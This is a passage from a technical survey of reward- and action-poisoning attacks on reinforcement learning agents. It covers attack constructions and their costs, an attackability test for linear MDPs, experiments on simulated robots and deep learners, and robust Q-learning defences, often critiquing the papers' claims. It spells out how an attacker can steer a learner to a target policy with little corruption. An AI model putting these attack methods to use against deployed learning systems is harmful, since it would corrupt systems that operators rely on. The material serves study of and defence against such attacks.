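This caution makes the false rewards large. In the two-action world with ten-step episodes and a margin of 0.1, an attacker who knows the average rewards exactly reports 0.8 − 0.1 + 9 × (0.8 − 1) = −1.1 for action A at the first step. An attacker who also knew that both actions lead back to the same state could report 0.7. Before any data come in, the attacker knows only a range for the average rewards, and if that range is −1 to 1, the first false reward is −19.1.

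For a learner whose regret grows as √T, Rangi and colleagues prove that the attacker's total cost grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Repeating this attack on L such learners costs on the order of L√T, whereas the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues costs on the order of T log L + L√T.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the learner's ordinary regret guarantee still holds when the rewards are falsified. Such guarantees usually require rewards drawn from a fixed distribution with a known range. The falsified rewards can lie far outside the range of the true ones, and they change as the attacker's estimates improve.

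### When rewards have a minimum

An operator whose true rewards are all near 1 could discard a reward of −19. If the learner in the two-action world rejects any reward below 0.8, B's true reward, the attacker can lower A's reward only to 0.8, which makes A and B tie. To put B ahead, the attacker has to raise B's reward every time the learner chooses it. With a margin of 0.1, these increases total about 100,000 over a million steps, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

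An attacker who knows T in advance can lower the total cost by choosing a smaller subsidy m for longer runs. The subsidies cost at most mT. A learner with regret at most √T chooses A at most √T/m times, and each choice costs the attacker 0.2. The total is smallest when m is about 0.45/T^(1/4), where it is about 0.9 T^(3/4), or 28,000 over a million steps. The minimum reward raises the cost of this attack considerably, but the cost can still grow more slowly than T because the attacker only has to break a tie.

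In a different kind of bounded reward problem, lowering the wrong action's reward to the minimum does not even achieve a tie. Rangi and colleagues construct an example with two states, two-step episodes, and rewards between 0 and 1.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |

The target policy is to stay put in each state. Staying twice in the first state gives the learner 0.5. Even if the attacker reports 0 for moving to the second state, the learner gets 0.6 by moving and then staying there, so the attacker can't make moving unattractive. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues treat this example as a special case of their test, with a best achievable margin of −0.1.

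The impossibility result assumes that the attacker never changes the reward of a target action. Without that rule, the attacker could succeed by raising the reward for staying in the first state to slightly above 0.3. But it would have to add about 0.1 in every episode that starts there, and that amount can't shrink as T grows.

The rule also excludes some cheap attacks. Suppose every episode starts in the first state. The attacker can report 0 for every move and 0.4 instead of 0.6 for staying in the second state. Moving and then staying now gives only 0.4, so the target policy is the best one. A learner that follows it never reaches the second state, so the attacker rarely has to falsify the reward there. The total cost still grows more slowly than T. If a fixed share of episodes starts in the second state, this advantage disappears. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues allow for this by requiring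 honest rewards for target actions only in states that the target policy visits. (They also show that features shared between actions can prevent cheap attacks.)

### Changing actions as well as rewards

An attacker might also replace the learner's action before it reaches the environment. Rangi and colleagues show that this alone isn't enough in the same example. When the learner tries to leave the first state, the attacker can let it move, which gives a higher total reward than staying, or make it stay, which gives the same reward as choosing to stay. Moving therefore never looks worse than staying.

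Liu and Lai had already studied attacks that change only the agent's actions in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their attacker can succeed against an efficient learner without knowing the environment, but only for target policies that meet an extra condition. For other policies, they warn that the amount of manipulation may grow linearly or the attack may fail.

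Manipulating both actions and rewards is much stronger than manipulating either alone. Whenever the learner picks an action other than the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The next state is then the same as if the learner had picked the target action, so deviating cannot lead to higher future rewards. The only difference the learner observes is that it doesn't receive the target action's reward.

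If the target actions' average rewards are all at least b, each wrong choice appears to lose at least b, so a learner with regret R makes at most R/b wrong choices. In the two-state example b is 0.25, so a learner with regret 1,000 makes at most 4,000 wrong choices. The attacker doesn't need to know or estimate anything about the environment. Only target actions take effect, so the attacker controls the environment completely from the first episode. Changing the learner's beliefs then mainly reduces how often the attacker has to intervene.

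The theorem covers any target policy, but it assumes that every average reward is above the minimum. In the two-action world, if B's average reward equals the minimum, replacing A with B and reporting the minimum reward produces the same tie as before. The attack also requires control over the learner's actions, which someone who can only post fake clicks doesn't have.

Against learners with √T regret, the combined attack needs total corruption that grows as √T, and Rangi and colleagues prove that this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses an existing robust algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is on the order of √T + C² when the total corruption is C. If C grows more slowly than √T, C² grows more slowly than T, so the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy in most episodes. Therefore, no attack whose corruption grows more slowly than √T can guarantee success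 against every learner with √T regret. The bound is for the hardest such learner to attack, and others may require less corruption. In bandit problems, which have only one state, an attacker may need only on the order of log T changes to the learner's actions.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) give another attack for unknown environments with bounded rewards. It changes only the rewards, and the total corruption is on the order of T^(3/4), which for a million episodes is about 32 times √T, ignoring constants. Their theorem applies to one class of model-based learners and assumes the attacker's data are good enough to certify the attack. It is therefore consistent with the impossibility result, which is only that such attacks fail in some environments.

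| Attack | What the attacker changes | Range of false rewards | Order of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, L learners | Rewards | Unlimited | T log L + L√T |
| Rangi and colleagues, one learner | Rewards | Unlimited | √T |
| Rangi and colleagues, one learner | Rewards and actions | Limited | √T |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, one learner | Rewards | Limited | T^(3/4), under further conditions |

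The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and the first row assumes learners with √T regret.

### Learning the attack while the victim trains

In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), the attacker explores while it attacks, starting with a guess and improving it after every batch of the victim's experience. It can falsify both the reward and the next state the victim observes. It knows neither the victim's algorithm nor the transition probabilities, but it does know which states can follow each action. Li and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because an attacker could learn the possible next states by watching.

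With probability q(s, a), the attacker replaces the next state with a random choice among the states that could have occurred. As in Ma and colleagues' attack on stored data, the goal is to make the target action best by a margin while changing the environment as little as possible. The attacker minimises the sum of squared changes to the rewards plus a weighted sum of the squared values of q. Any shortfall in the margin adds a penalty that grows over time.

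The false rewards must also satisfy the Bellman equation for the Q-values the attacker wants to produce. Penalising squared errors in this equation would require two independent samples of the next state, because the square of an average differs from the average of squares, and a live environment supplies only one. Li and colleagues avoid this with an inner problem whose solution is the false reward itself. After each observed step, the attacker moves r̃(s, a) a little towards

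Q̃(s, a) − γ Q̃(s′, π†(s′)),

where Q̃ is the attacker's desired table and s′ is the next state it reports. This is a sampled version of Huang and Zhu's method of working out false rewards from a desired Q-table. The attacker adjusts Q̃ and q by similar small steps.

The only test is a maze with γ = 0.9, where each attempted move leaves the agent in place with probability 0.7. Moves give −1, undesirable cells give −5, and reaching the goal gives 10. The attacker tried to make a Q-learning agent cross the undesirable cells. Over five runs, the agent on average learned to do so with the intended margin of 1. With more weight on limiting false states, the attacker relied more on false rewards.

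In this test, the environment supplies one experience of every state-action pair at each iteration, so the victim never has to find its way to a remote state. Reaching remote states was the main difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' chain.

The attack also raises the reward of a target action. The attacker therefore has to keep raising it after the victim has adopted the policy, and the total corruption grows in proportion to time. The objective counts each state-action pair once, however often the victim visits it, so "as little as possible" refers to changes in the environment and not to the total corruption over a run. Because q multiplies the Q-values in the Bellman equation, the problem is no longer convex, and a search by small improvements may reach only a local optimum. Li and colleagues give no bound on corruption and leave the convergence of the method to future work. Yang and colleagues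 cite a 2025 follow-up, *Online reward poisoning in reinforcement learning with convergence guarantee*, among attacks that learn from interaction, but convergence alone would not make the total corruption sublinear.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) covers deep reinforcement learning, where proven regret guarantees are rare, by replacing the no-regret condition with a general assumption about the learner. The attack adjusts each reward according to how close the chosen action is to the target action. In the 2025 journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh look for the attack in their framework that needs the smallest change at any single step. They report that it leads several current deep learners to a variety of target policies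 within limited budgets.

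## Attacks on learners that approximate values with features or neural networks

Learners for larger problems can't keep a separate table entry for every state and action, so they describe each state-action pair by a list of numbers, called features, and learn how much weight to give each one. A false reward for one action changes the weights, which also changes the value estimates for every other action with overlapping features. Some attacks therefore need much more reward corruption, and attacks that need only a little can become impossible.

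### Actions that share features

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study this effect in linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs). Each state-action pair has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, with length at most 1. The reward is φ(s, a)·θ, the sum of the features multiplied by unknown weights θ. The next state is drawn from a mixture of d fixed probability distributions, in proportions determined by the features. Q-values are then also linear in the features. Episodes last H steps, and the weights may differ from step to step. A Q-table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

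A one-step example shows how shared features can protect a learner. Suppose action A has the single feature 1, action B has the feature 0.5, and the true weight θ is 1, so A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.5. The attacker wants the learner to choose B and leaves B's reward truthful to keep the total attack cost sublinear. But the only weight that fits B's reward is θ = 1, since 0.5θ must equal 0.5. With that weight, A's estimated reward is twice B's, whatever the attacker reports for A.

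The attacker can still mislead this learner temporarily. Suppose the attacker reports −1 for A, and the learner fits the weight by least squares and picks the action with the higher estimate. After n tries of A and k tries of B, the fitted weight is (0.25k − n) / (n + 0.25k). B has the higher estimate only while this weight is negative, that is, while k is below 4n. Every uncorrupted reward for B raises the weight, so the learner keeps returning to A about once in every five steps, forever. At each return the attacker must change the reward by 2, which averages 0.4 per step. A larger change makes the returns rarer, but the average never falls below 0.25 per step.

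A second feature can remove this protection. Let A have the features (1, 1) and B the features (0.5, 0), with true weights (1, 0). The rewards are 1 and 0.5, as before. B's honest reward fixes the first weight at 1 but has no influence on the second, because B's second feature is zero. If the attacker reports 0 for A, the weights (1, −1) fit all the data, and B comes out ahead by 0.5. (To respect the limit on the length of feature vectors, one can halve all the features, which also halves the rewards and the margin.)

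In general, uncorrupted rewards for the target actions determine the weights in every direction that the features of those actions span, so the attacker can control the weights only in the remaining directions.

### A test for cheap attacks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a test that an attacker who knows the environment can run in advance. Write θ̃ for the false weights, π† for the target policy, and Q̃ for the value, under the false rewards, of taking an action and following the target policy afterwards. The test is to

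maximise m

subject to

Q̃(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̃(s, a) + m for every action a other than π†(s),

φ(s, π†(s))·θ̃ = φ(s, π†(s))·θ,

‖θ̃‖ ≤ √d.

The first two constraints apply at every step to every state that the target policy reaches at that step with positive probability. They require the target action to beat the others by a margin m and keep its true reward. The third limits the size of the false weights at every step. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the largest possible margin, m* (written ε* in the paper). The solution is optimal only in its margin and need not be the smallest or fastest attack.

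In the one-feature example, m* is −0.5. In the two-feature example with halved features, it is 0.25, because the third constraint keeps the second weight from falling below −1.

If m* is positive, the solution also defines the attack. The attacker reports a reward of φ(s, a)·θ̃ whenever the learner departs from the target policy or is in a state that the target policy never visits, and otherwise reports the true reward. The total attack cost then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, as with other attacks on no-regret learners.

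### Which learners the theorem covers

A problem is attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. By the theorem, a problem is attackable if and only if m* is positive.

So a positive m* means that every no-regret learner is vulnerable. A negative m* means only that at least one no-regret learner resists all attacks that use little total corruption. The proof shows this for LSVI-UCB, a standard learner for linear MDPs. LSVI-UCB works backwards from the last step of an episode, uses least squares to fit weights to the reward plus the highest estimated value of the next state, and adds a bonus to actions whose features are rare in its data.

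The proof assumes that an attack on LSVI-UCB succeeds with total corruption that grows more slowly than T, and derives a contradiction. The learner would follow the target policy in nearly every episode, so it would visit each state-action pair on the target's route a number of times proportional to T, and the average corruption per visit would go to zero. Its estimates for the target actions would therefore approach the true values, and their bonuses would vanish. But the learner would still rank the target actions first, so its weights would define false rewards that equal the true rewards for those actions and make them at least as good as the alternatives. These rewards would be a solution with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if m* is negative.

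This argument also requires the weights to satisfy the third constraint. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ensure this by replacing LSVI-UCB's usual constant penalty of 1 on large weights with a penalty of 4HS√(dt) in episode t, where S is the number of states. The modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner, but its regret bound grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T. Because the proof relies on this change, it doesn't cover the usual version, although the paper describes the result as applying to "vanilla" LSVI-UCB.

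Other learners may be vulnerable in the same environment. In the one-feature example, a learner could ignore the features and keep a separate average for each action. Many such learners are no-regret, and an attacker who reports a reward of 0 for A can make them choose B with total corruption that grows sublinearly. The protection therefore depends on the learner using the shared features, although Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call problems with a non-positive m* intrinsically robust.

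### Limits of the test

The case m* = 0 is less clear than the theorem implies. The full proof of impossibility covers only negative values, and the short argument for zero covers only attacks that don't change the target actions' rewards. In the two-action world with a minimum reward of 0.8, such attacks achieve only a tie, so m* is zero if that minimum replaces the third constraint. But adding a small amount to B's reward can break the tie at a sublinear total cost.

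The answer also depends on which limit applies to the false rewards. In Rangi and colleagues' two-state world, where the target policy is to stay put, the margin of −0.1 holds only if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. If only the length of the weights were limited, the attacker could report −1 for every move and achieve a margin of at least 0.9.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also consider limiting the attack to a change of Δ per step, and claim that m* then equals 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ), where Δ3 is Zhang and colleagues' threshold for a fixed attack. This formula gives the margin of that fixed attack, which also changes the target actions' rewards. In the original two-action world with Δ = 0.195, the formula gives a small positive margin. But if B's reward stays at 0.8, the attacker can lower A's only to 0.805, so A is still the better action.

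The test can also fail because it values states that the target policy never visits as if the learner would follow the target policy there, when the learner may find something better. Suppose every episode in the two-state world starts in the first state. The attacker reports 0 for leaving it and 0.2 for staying in the second state, but leaves the reward for moving back at its true value of 1. These rewards satisfy the constraints with a margin of 0.25. But the learner can earn 1 by leaving and returning, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the attack fails. An attacker with a table can lower the reward for moving back as well. With shared features this may be impossible, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

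### Attacking without knowing the environment

The T^(3/4) attack for unknown environments applies the same idea in two stages. During the first √T episodes, the attacker estimates how the features predict what happens next, and may falsify the rewards of all actions, including the target ones, to steer the learner onto the target policy. Once the attacker is confident that the target policy looks best, it keeps the false rewards fixed and collects episodes in which the learner follows that policy.

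The attacker knows the true rewards from those episodes, so it can estimate how good the target policy is. In the second stage, it looks for penalties that are zero for the target actions and large enough for all others. It also temporarily corrects the target actions' rewards to offset the false rewards from the first stage.

If the first stage lasts K episodes, the main terms of the cost bound are √(TK) and T/√K. A longer first stage improves the estimates but distorts the learner's history more. The two terms balance at K = √T, which is 1,000 episodes out of a million. The theorem assumes that the learner still has a suitable regret bound after the switch between stages. If either stage fails to find a suitable attack, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but this means only that this method failed.

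### Predictions for simulated robots

Few realistic problems are linear in known features. To test their theory on continuous control tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. In Half-Cheetah, the attacker wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards instead of forwards. In MountainCar, where a car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, the attacker wanted it to climb the opposite hill. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. The researchers also used FrozenLake, a small grid world.

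CTRL finds different features each time it runs, so the same task can be attackable in one run and robust in another. For each task, the researchers collected 100 representations of each kind and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the growth of the total corruption and the learner's final behaviour matched the prediction.

| Task | Predicted attackable: growth matched | Predicted attackable: behaviour matched | Predicted robust: growth matched | Predicted robust: behaviour matched |
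|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were accurate, but they concern the learned representations. The test can't be measuring a property of the robot alone, because Half-Cheetah can be attackable or robust depending on the training run. The researchers also stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings to obtain both attackable and robust representations. A poor representation might make it hard for the learner to acquire any skill, including the one the attacker wants, and the results don't distinguish this from genuine robustness.

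The check on growth is also crude. It fits a straight line to the total corruption in the first 500 episodes and counts the growth as sublinear if the later total stays mostly below that line. An attack whose corruption per episode halved and then stayed constant would pass, even though its total would still grow linearly in T.

A separate experiment added noise to artificial linear problems with 20 states, five actions and ten features. When m* was more than 0.1 from zero, even the strongest noise in the reward weights changed the verdict in at most 2% of cases. When m* was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell to 60%. Noise in the transitions never changed the verdict, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels, which is a serious weakness for an attacker who has to learn the features from data.

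### Deep reinforcement learning with few false rewards

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks that develop their own features during training, and exact calculations like those above are not possible. Xu, Zeng and Singh's *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore looks for attacks that work well in practice. The attacker aims only to make the learner perform badly. The attacker knows which states and actions are possible but not the learning algorithm or how the environment works, and has too little memory and computing power to learn from what it observes.

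An optimal attack in their sense would leave the learner with the worst possible policy for a given number of falsified rewards and a given per-step bound Δ. They don't try to find this attack, and instead give the learner a fixed false reward function. The policies that look best under this function should perform badly under the true rewards. The function should also give the true rewards for the actions those policies take, so that the attacker rarely has to intervene once the learner adopts one of them.

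They propose two attacks of this kind, each of which starts from a randomly generated policy:

- **Action evasion** subtracts Δ whenever the learner's action is close to the one the random policy would take. The learner learns to avoid that action in each state.
- **Action inducing** subtracts Δ whenever the learner's action is not close to the random policy's. The learner learns to imitate the random policy.

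In a maze whose only route to the exit passes ten crossroads with four directions each, action evasion has about a 94% chance of blocking the right direction at least once, because it makes one random direction unattractive at each crossroads. In an open field, the learner can reach the exit without the blocked directions, and action inducing does more damage because a random policy is unlikely to reach the exit.

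### Proofs and their assumptions

The theorems assume that the learner is efficient in any fixed environment. With probability at least 1 − p, it must find a nearly optimal policy within T steps, and its actions must differ from the optimal ones by no more than a small amount δ on average. If Δ is large enough, action evasion then leaves the learner, with the same probability, no better off than the best policy that avoids all the penalised actions. With a finite set of actions, the expected number of falsified rewards is at most

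(1 − p)δT + pT.

For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6% of all steps. The theorem for action inducing gives the same bound on the number of false rewards, and the learner does no better than the best policy that stays close to the random one.

Xu and colleagues don't prove that deep learners satisfy the assumption. An attacker who doesn't know the environment also can't calculate how large Δ must be. The guarantee is weak if the best policy that avoids the penalties is nearly as good as the optimal one.

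A learner with three actions that acts at random in 10% of steps keeps triggering the action-evasion penalty in at least 3.3% of steps and the action-inducing penalty in at least 6.7%. In the main experiments, the attacker had to stop at a hard limit that was often well below these shares. After that, the learner received only true rewards, so it no longer faced the fixed false environment that the theorems require. The evidence that these attacks succeed is therefore experimental.

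### Results on deep learners

The experiments covered dueling and double dueling deep Q-learning on four tasks with a few discrete actions: CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot. Dueling deep Q-learning splits each Q-value into the value of the state and the advantage of the action. Double dueling deep Q-learning also uses separate networks to choose the best next action and to evaluate it, which reduces overestimation. Xu and colleagues attacked DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO on four simulated robots with continuous actions. The first three train a network that estimates Q-values, called a critic, alongside one that chooses actions. PPO adjusts its policy directly and doesn't learn Q-values.

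The attacker could falsify between 0.5% and 20% of rewards, and the total change per episode was also limited. Individual changes were large; in MountainCar, where every step gives a reward of −1, the attacker could subtract 2.5. Xu and colleagues say they kept the limit per episode below the difference in return between the best and worst policies, but the limits they list for MountainCar and Acrobot (200 and 500) exceed those differences (100 and 400).

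They measured damage by the best policy the learner found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. This standard is demanding for the attacker, since a learner that briefly found a good policy and then lost it would count as undamaged. The results for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, show how much the timing of false rewards matters, because the baseline attack made changes of the same size at random times.

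| Learner | No attack | Random times, 1% of steps | Action evasion, 1% | Action inducing, 1% | Action evasion, 2% | Action inducing, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 23 | 1,501 |
| SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 | 55 | 2,901 |

Each false reward in Hopper could differ from the true one by up to 25, while the best policy earns about 4 per step. But when 1% of the rewards are falsified, the changes can total only about 6% of what that policy would earn over the whole run. Action inducing did less damage with 2% of rewards falsified than with 1%, probably because results varied widely between runs.

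Random timing does little because it lowers the average reward of every action equally. If all episodes have the same length, this doesn't change which policy is best. Reversing the sign of rewards also did little when the attacker could alter only 1% of them, because the attacker would have to reverse nearly every reward to make bad policies look good. SAC scored 3,521 in Hopper under this attack.

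For deep Q-learning, both attacks usually worked, but they failed against the dueling version in LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suspect that this learner didn't meet their efficiency assumption. In MountainCar, action inducing did more harm than action evasion. When the researchers removed the limit on the number of false rewards there, the learner soon stopped taking most of the penalised actions, as the theory predicts.

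An attacker who already has a good policy can do more damage with action evasion by penalising that policy's actions instead of random ones. On the Swimmer robot, PPO averaged 30.07 per episode without an attack, 14.75 when the attacker used a random policy, and −2.16 when it used an expert policy. The attack from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* only reduced the average to 25.49 under the same limits and took about 52 times as long to compute as action evasion.

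### More recent attacks on learned values

Later attacks use more knowledge of the learner or different kinds of data. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Policy Contrast Attack on deep learners that train on stored data. The attack raises the rewards of poor policies in the data and lowers those of good ones. The stored data don't change with the learner's behaviour, so a change in behaviour can't reduce how much the attacker has to alter the rewards.

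The attack in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* reacts to the learner's value estimates and assumes that the attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm. An attacker in the position that Xu and colleagues describe would have to obtain or imitate those estimates before using this attack.

*When Critics Disagree* (2026) instead uses disagreement between the learner's critics about an action's value to time attacks on SAC in a wireless network. When the critics disagree, the attacker subtracts a bounded amount from the reward with a fixed probability, and it leaves all other steps alone, so its attacks are sparse and irregular. According to the paper, the attacker needs no information about the environment beyond the observed reward. However, it must still see or approximate the critics' estimates.

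## Q-learning that tolerates a corrupted fraction of its rewards

Some attackers can reach only a few of the learner's rewards but can change those by any amount. Examples include a small group of fake users among many real ones and an intruder who can occasionally jam a sensor. Ordinary Q-learning has no protection against such an attacker, even when the corrupted fraction ε is tiny. A learner that stores its past rewards and averages them carefully can limit the damage. Sreejeet Maity and Aritra Mitra worked out by how much in a series of papers from 2024 to 2026.

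### One false reward in a hundred

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) starts with an attacker who, with probability ε, replaces each reward with a draw from a fixed distribution. This shifts the average reward for each state-action pair from its true value r to (1 − ε)r + εc, where c is the average false value, and Q-learning converges to the Q-function for these shifted averages.

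In the two-action world, an attacker who corrupts only 1% of B's rewards can push B's learned value arbitrarily high. If the attacker replaces one in a hundred of B's rewards with 100, B's average reward becomes 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.792, and its value converges to 17.92. A's value rises only to 1 + 0.9 × 17.92 = 17.13, so the learner settles on B. If the false rewards are 10,000 instead, B's value converges to about 1,008.

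Maity and Mitra prove that the error has no upper limit, using a problem in which the learner faces its only real choice once. Going left gives a reward of d and going right gives −d, and both lead to equally good futures. With probability ε, the attacker reports −C for left and C for right, where

C = [(2 − ε)d + κ] / ε.

The average reward then becomes −d − κ for left and d + κ for right. The learner prefers the wrong direction, and both of its estimates are off by 2d + κ. The attacker can make κ as large as it wants. For d = 1, κ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the false readings are −299 for left and 299 for right.

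### Who decides which rewards are false

In this model, which statisticians call Huber contamination, a biased coin flip determines at each step whether the attacker may interfere. The defence in the 2024 paper also covers a stronger attacker that sees all the learner's data and chooses when to corrupt a reward. At every step, the total number of corrupted iterations can be at most a fraction ε of the iterations so far. With ε = 0.01, the attacker has to wait until the hundredth iteration for its first false report, but it can then choose which rewards to corrupt, for example by erasing unusually high honest ones.

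The 2024 learner is synchronous, meaning that in every iteration it receives a reward and a sampled next state for every state-action pair. This requires a simulator or something similar. Because every pair gets a reward in every iteration, a limit on corrupted iterations also limits the corrupted share of each pair's rewards.

### Why the learner can't just discard large rewards

If the learner knows that honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can replace any reward below 0 with 0 and any reward above 1 with 1. One false reward in a hundred can then lower A's average only from 1 to 0.99 and raise B's only from 0.8 to 0.802. If honest rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄, the attacker can shift an average by at most 2εr̄.

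For small ε, this simple rule has a better guarantee than Maity and Mitra's algorithm, whose error grows with √ε. But the rule requires a known range for honest rewards. If honest rewards are occasionally very large, as with insurance claims or sales figures, any fixed cut-off either removes honest data or lets in large false readings. Maity and Mitra's algorithm is most useful for such rewards because it only requires their mean and variance to be bounded.

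### The robust algorithm

In each iteration, the learner does the following for every state-action pair:

1. It adds the new reward, true or false, to a stored history for that pair.
2. It estimates the pair's average reward from the whole history with a trimmed mean, a method due to Lugosi and Mendelson.
3. If the estimate is larger in size than a threshold, it replaces the estimate with the threshold value, keeping the sign.
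4. It performs the usual Q-learning update, with the estimate in place of the latest reward.

To compute the trimmed mean, the learner splits the history in half. It sorts the first half and sets a low and a high cut-off, each the same fraction of the way in from its end of the list. This fraction is 8ε plus an allowance that shrinks as data accumulate. In the second half, the learner replaces every reading beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, then averages all the readings.

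Suppose the second half of B's history holds 99 honest rewards near 0.8 and one false reading of 100, and the cut-offs are 0.6 and 1.0. The false reading counts as 1.0, so the average is 0.802 instead of 1.792. A reading of a million would also count as 1.0. The attacker can't move the cut-offs far, because even if all its false readings were in the first half, they would make up only a fraction 2ε of that half, well below 8ε.

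The same reasoning explains the √ε. If honest rewards have standard deviation σ, at most a fraction ε of them can be more than σ/√ε from their mean. The cut-offs are therefore within roughly that distance of the mean, and so is any false reading after trimming. A fraction ε of readings, each wrong by about σ/√ε, shifts the average by about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, however large the false readings originally were.

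The 2024 guarantee requires ε to be below 1/16. At ε = 1/16, 8ε equals one half, and the two cut-offs meet in the middle of the list.

The third step uses a threshold because the trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability, and a single wild estimate could spread through the Q-table. The proof also needs the table's entries to be bounded with certainty, because it uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds the sum of many random errors only if each error is bounded. The threshold starts at twice the known reward bound and later follows the accuracy expected of the trimmed mean. Once the learner has enough data, the threshold almost never changes an estimate.

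### Learning from one pair at a time

In practice, a learner usually sees a reward only for the action it has just taken. Maity and Mitra's asynchronous version, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, updates one table entry per step and returns to the coin model of contamination. The attacker can still choose each false reward based on the history, the time, and the current state and action.

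The guarantee applies to a learner that gathers data with a fixed policy. This policy must give every action a positive probability and be able to take the learner from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle. Because the learner does not act on its improving estimates, the guarantee covers the accuracy of the final Q-table, not the rewards collected during learning. The first version of the theorem also assumes that the state at each step is drawn independently from the policy's long-run distribution.

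Let λ be the share of steps that go to the rarest state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the table after T steps is at most

(initial error) / T + c₁ σ̃ log T √(log(|S||A|T/δ)) / [λ^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(5/2) √T] + c₂ σ√ε / [λ(1 − γ)].

Here σ bounds the standard deviation of honest rewards, σ̃ is the larger of σ and the bound on average rewards, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first two terms vanish with more data, at about the rate known for Q-learning without an attack. The third term remains however long the learner trains. It halves when the corrupted fraction falls to a quarter of its previous value, and it grows tenfold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Maity and Mitra emphasise in their conference slides that this final error depends on the corrupted fraction and not on the magnitude of the false rewards.

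The factor 1/(1 − γ) also appears in Huang and Zhu's Lipschitz bound, since an error in every reward estimate can add up over all future steps. The factor 1/λ may come from the proof, which adds up errors as if every pair received an update at every step. Maity and Mitra attribute it to the difficulty of estimating rewards for rarely visited pairs, but once every reward estimate is within e of the truth, the Lipschitz bound puts the corresponding Q-function within e/(1 − γ) of Q*, however rare a pair is.

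The lay summary on the ICML page for Maity and Mitra's paper goes further, claiming that the learner finds the best path as fast as it would with flawless data. This matches the terms that shrink with T but omits the one that remains as T grows. Even an accurate table guarantees the best action only if its error is less than half the action gap, which means below 0.1 in the two-action world.

The learner also starts slowly, because it sets every reward estimate to zero until it has probably visited every state-action pair often enough. A Q-table that starts at zero stays there during this period. With 100 pairs visited equally often, a million steps and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives a waiting period of about 140,000 steps.

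### Two problems that look the same

No learner can avoid an error on the order of σ√ε/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data. Maity and Mitra prove this with two problems, each with a single state and a single action. The uncorrupted reward is usually 0 in both, but with probability ε/[4(1 − ε)] it is σ/√ε in the first problem and −σ/√ε in the second.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the unusual rewards are 10 and −10, and each occurs about once in 400 honest rewards. The average reward is about 0.025 in the first problem and −0.025 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are about 0.25 and −0.25.

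The attacker chooses its false rewards to hide this difference:

| | Reward of 10 | Reward of 0 | Reward of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rewards, first problem | 0.25% | 99.75% | Never |
| False rewards, first problem | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Honest rewards, second problem | Never | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| False rewards, second problem | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| What the learner sees in either problem | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |

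The learner sees the same distribution in both problems, so it can't tell which one it is in. Any estimate close to one Q-value is far from the other. Maity and Mitra conclude that every learner has an error above σ√ε/[8(1 − γ)] with probability at least one quarter in at least one of the two problems.

The upper and lower bounds agree on how the remaining error depends on ε, σ and 1/(1 − γ). "Near-optimal" refers to this agreement, but the constants are far apart. Maity and Mitra use a constant of about 100 in the accuracy guarantee for the trimmed mean. For σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the upper bound on the remaining error is at least 100, even without the factor 1/λ, while the lower bound is 0.125. In the two-action world, the true values are about 10, so an error bound of 100 is too loose to be useful. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but only experiments can show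 this.

The lower bound also depends on noise in the honest rewards. The attacker can hide the difference between the two problems only because large honest rewards are rare enough to be mistaken for false ones. If honest rewards never vary, more than half of the readings for each pair are exactly right, and the learner can take the median. In the original two-action world, it would recover 1 and 0.8 exactly, whatever the attacker reported in the remaining steps. After an initial period, it would learn as well as an ordinary learner that isn't under attack.

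### What the learner has to know

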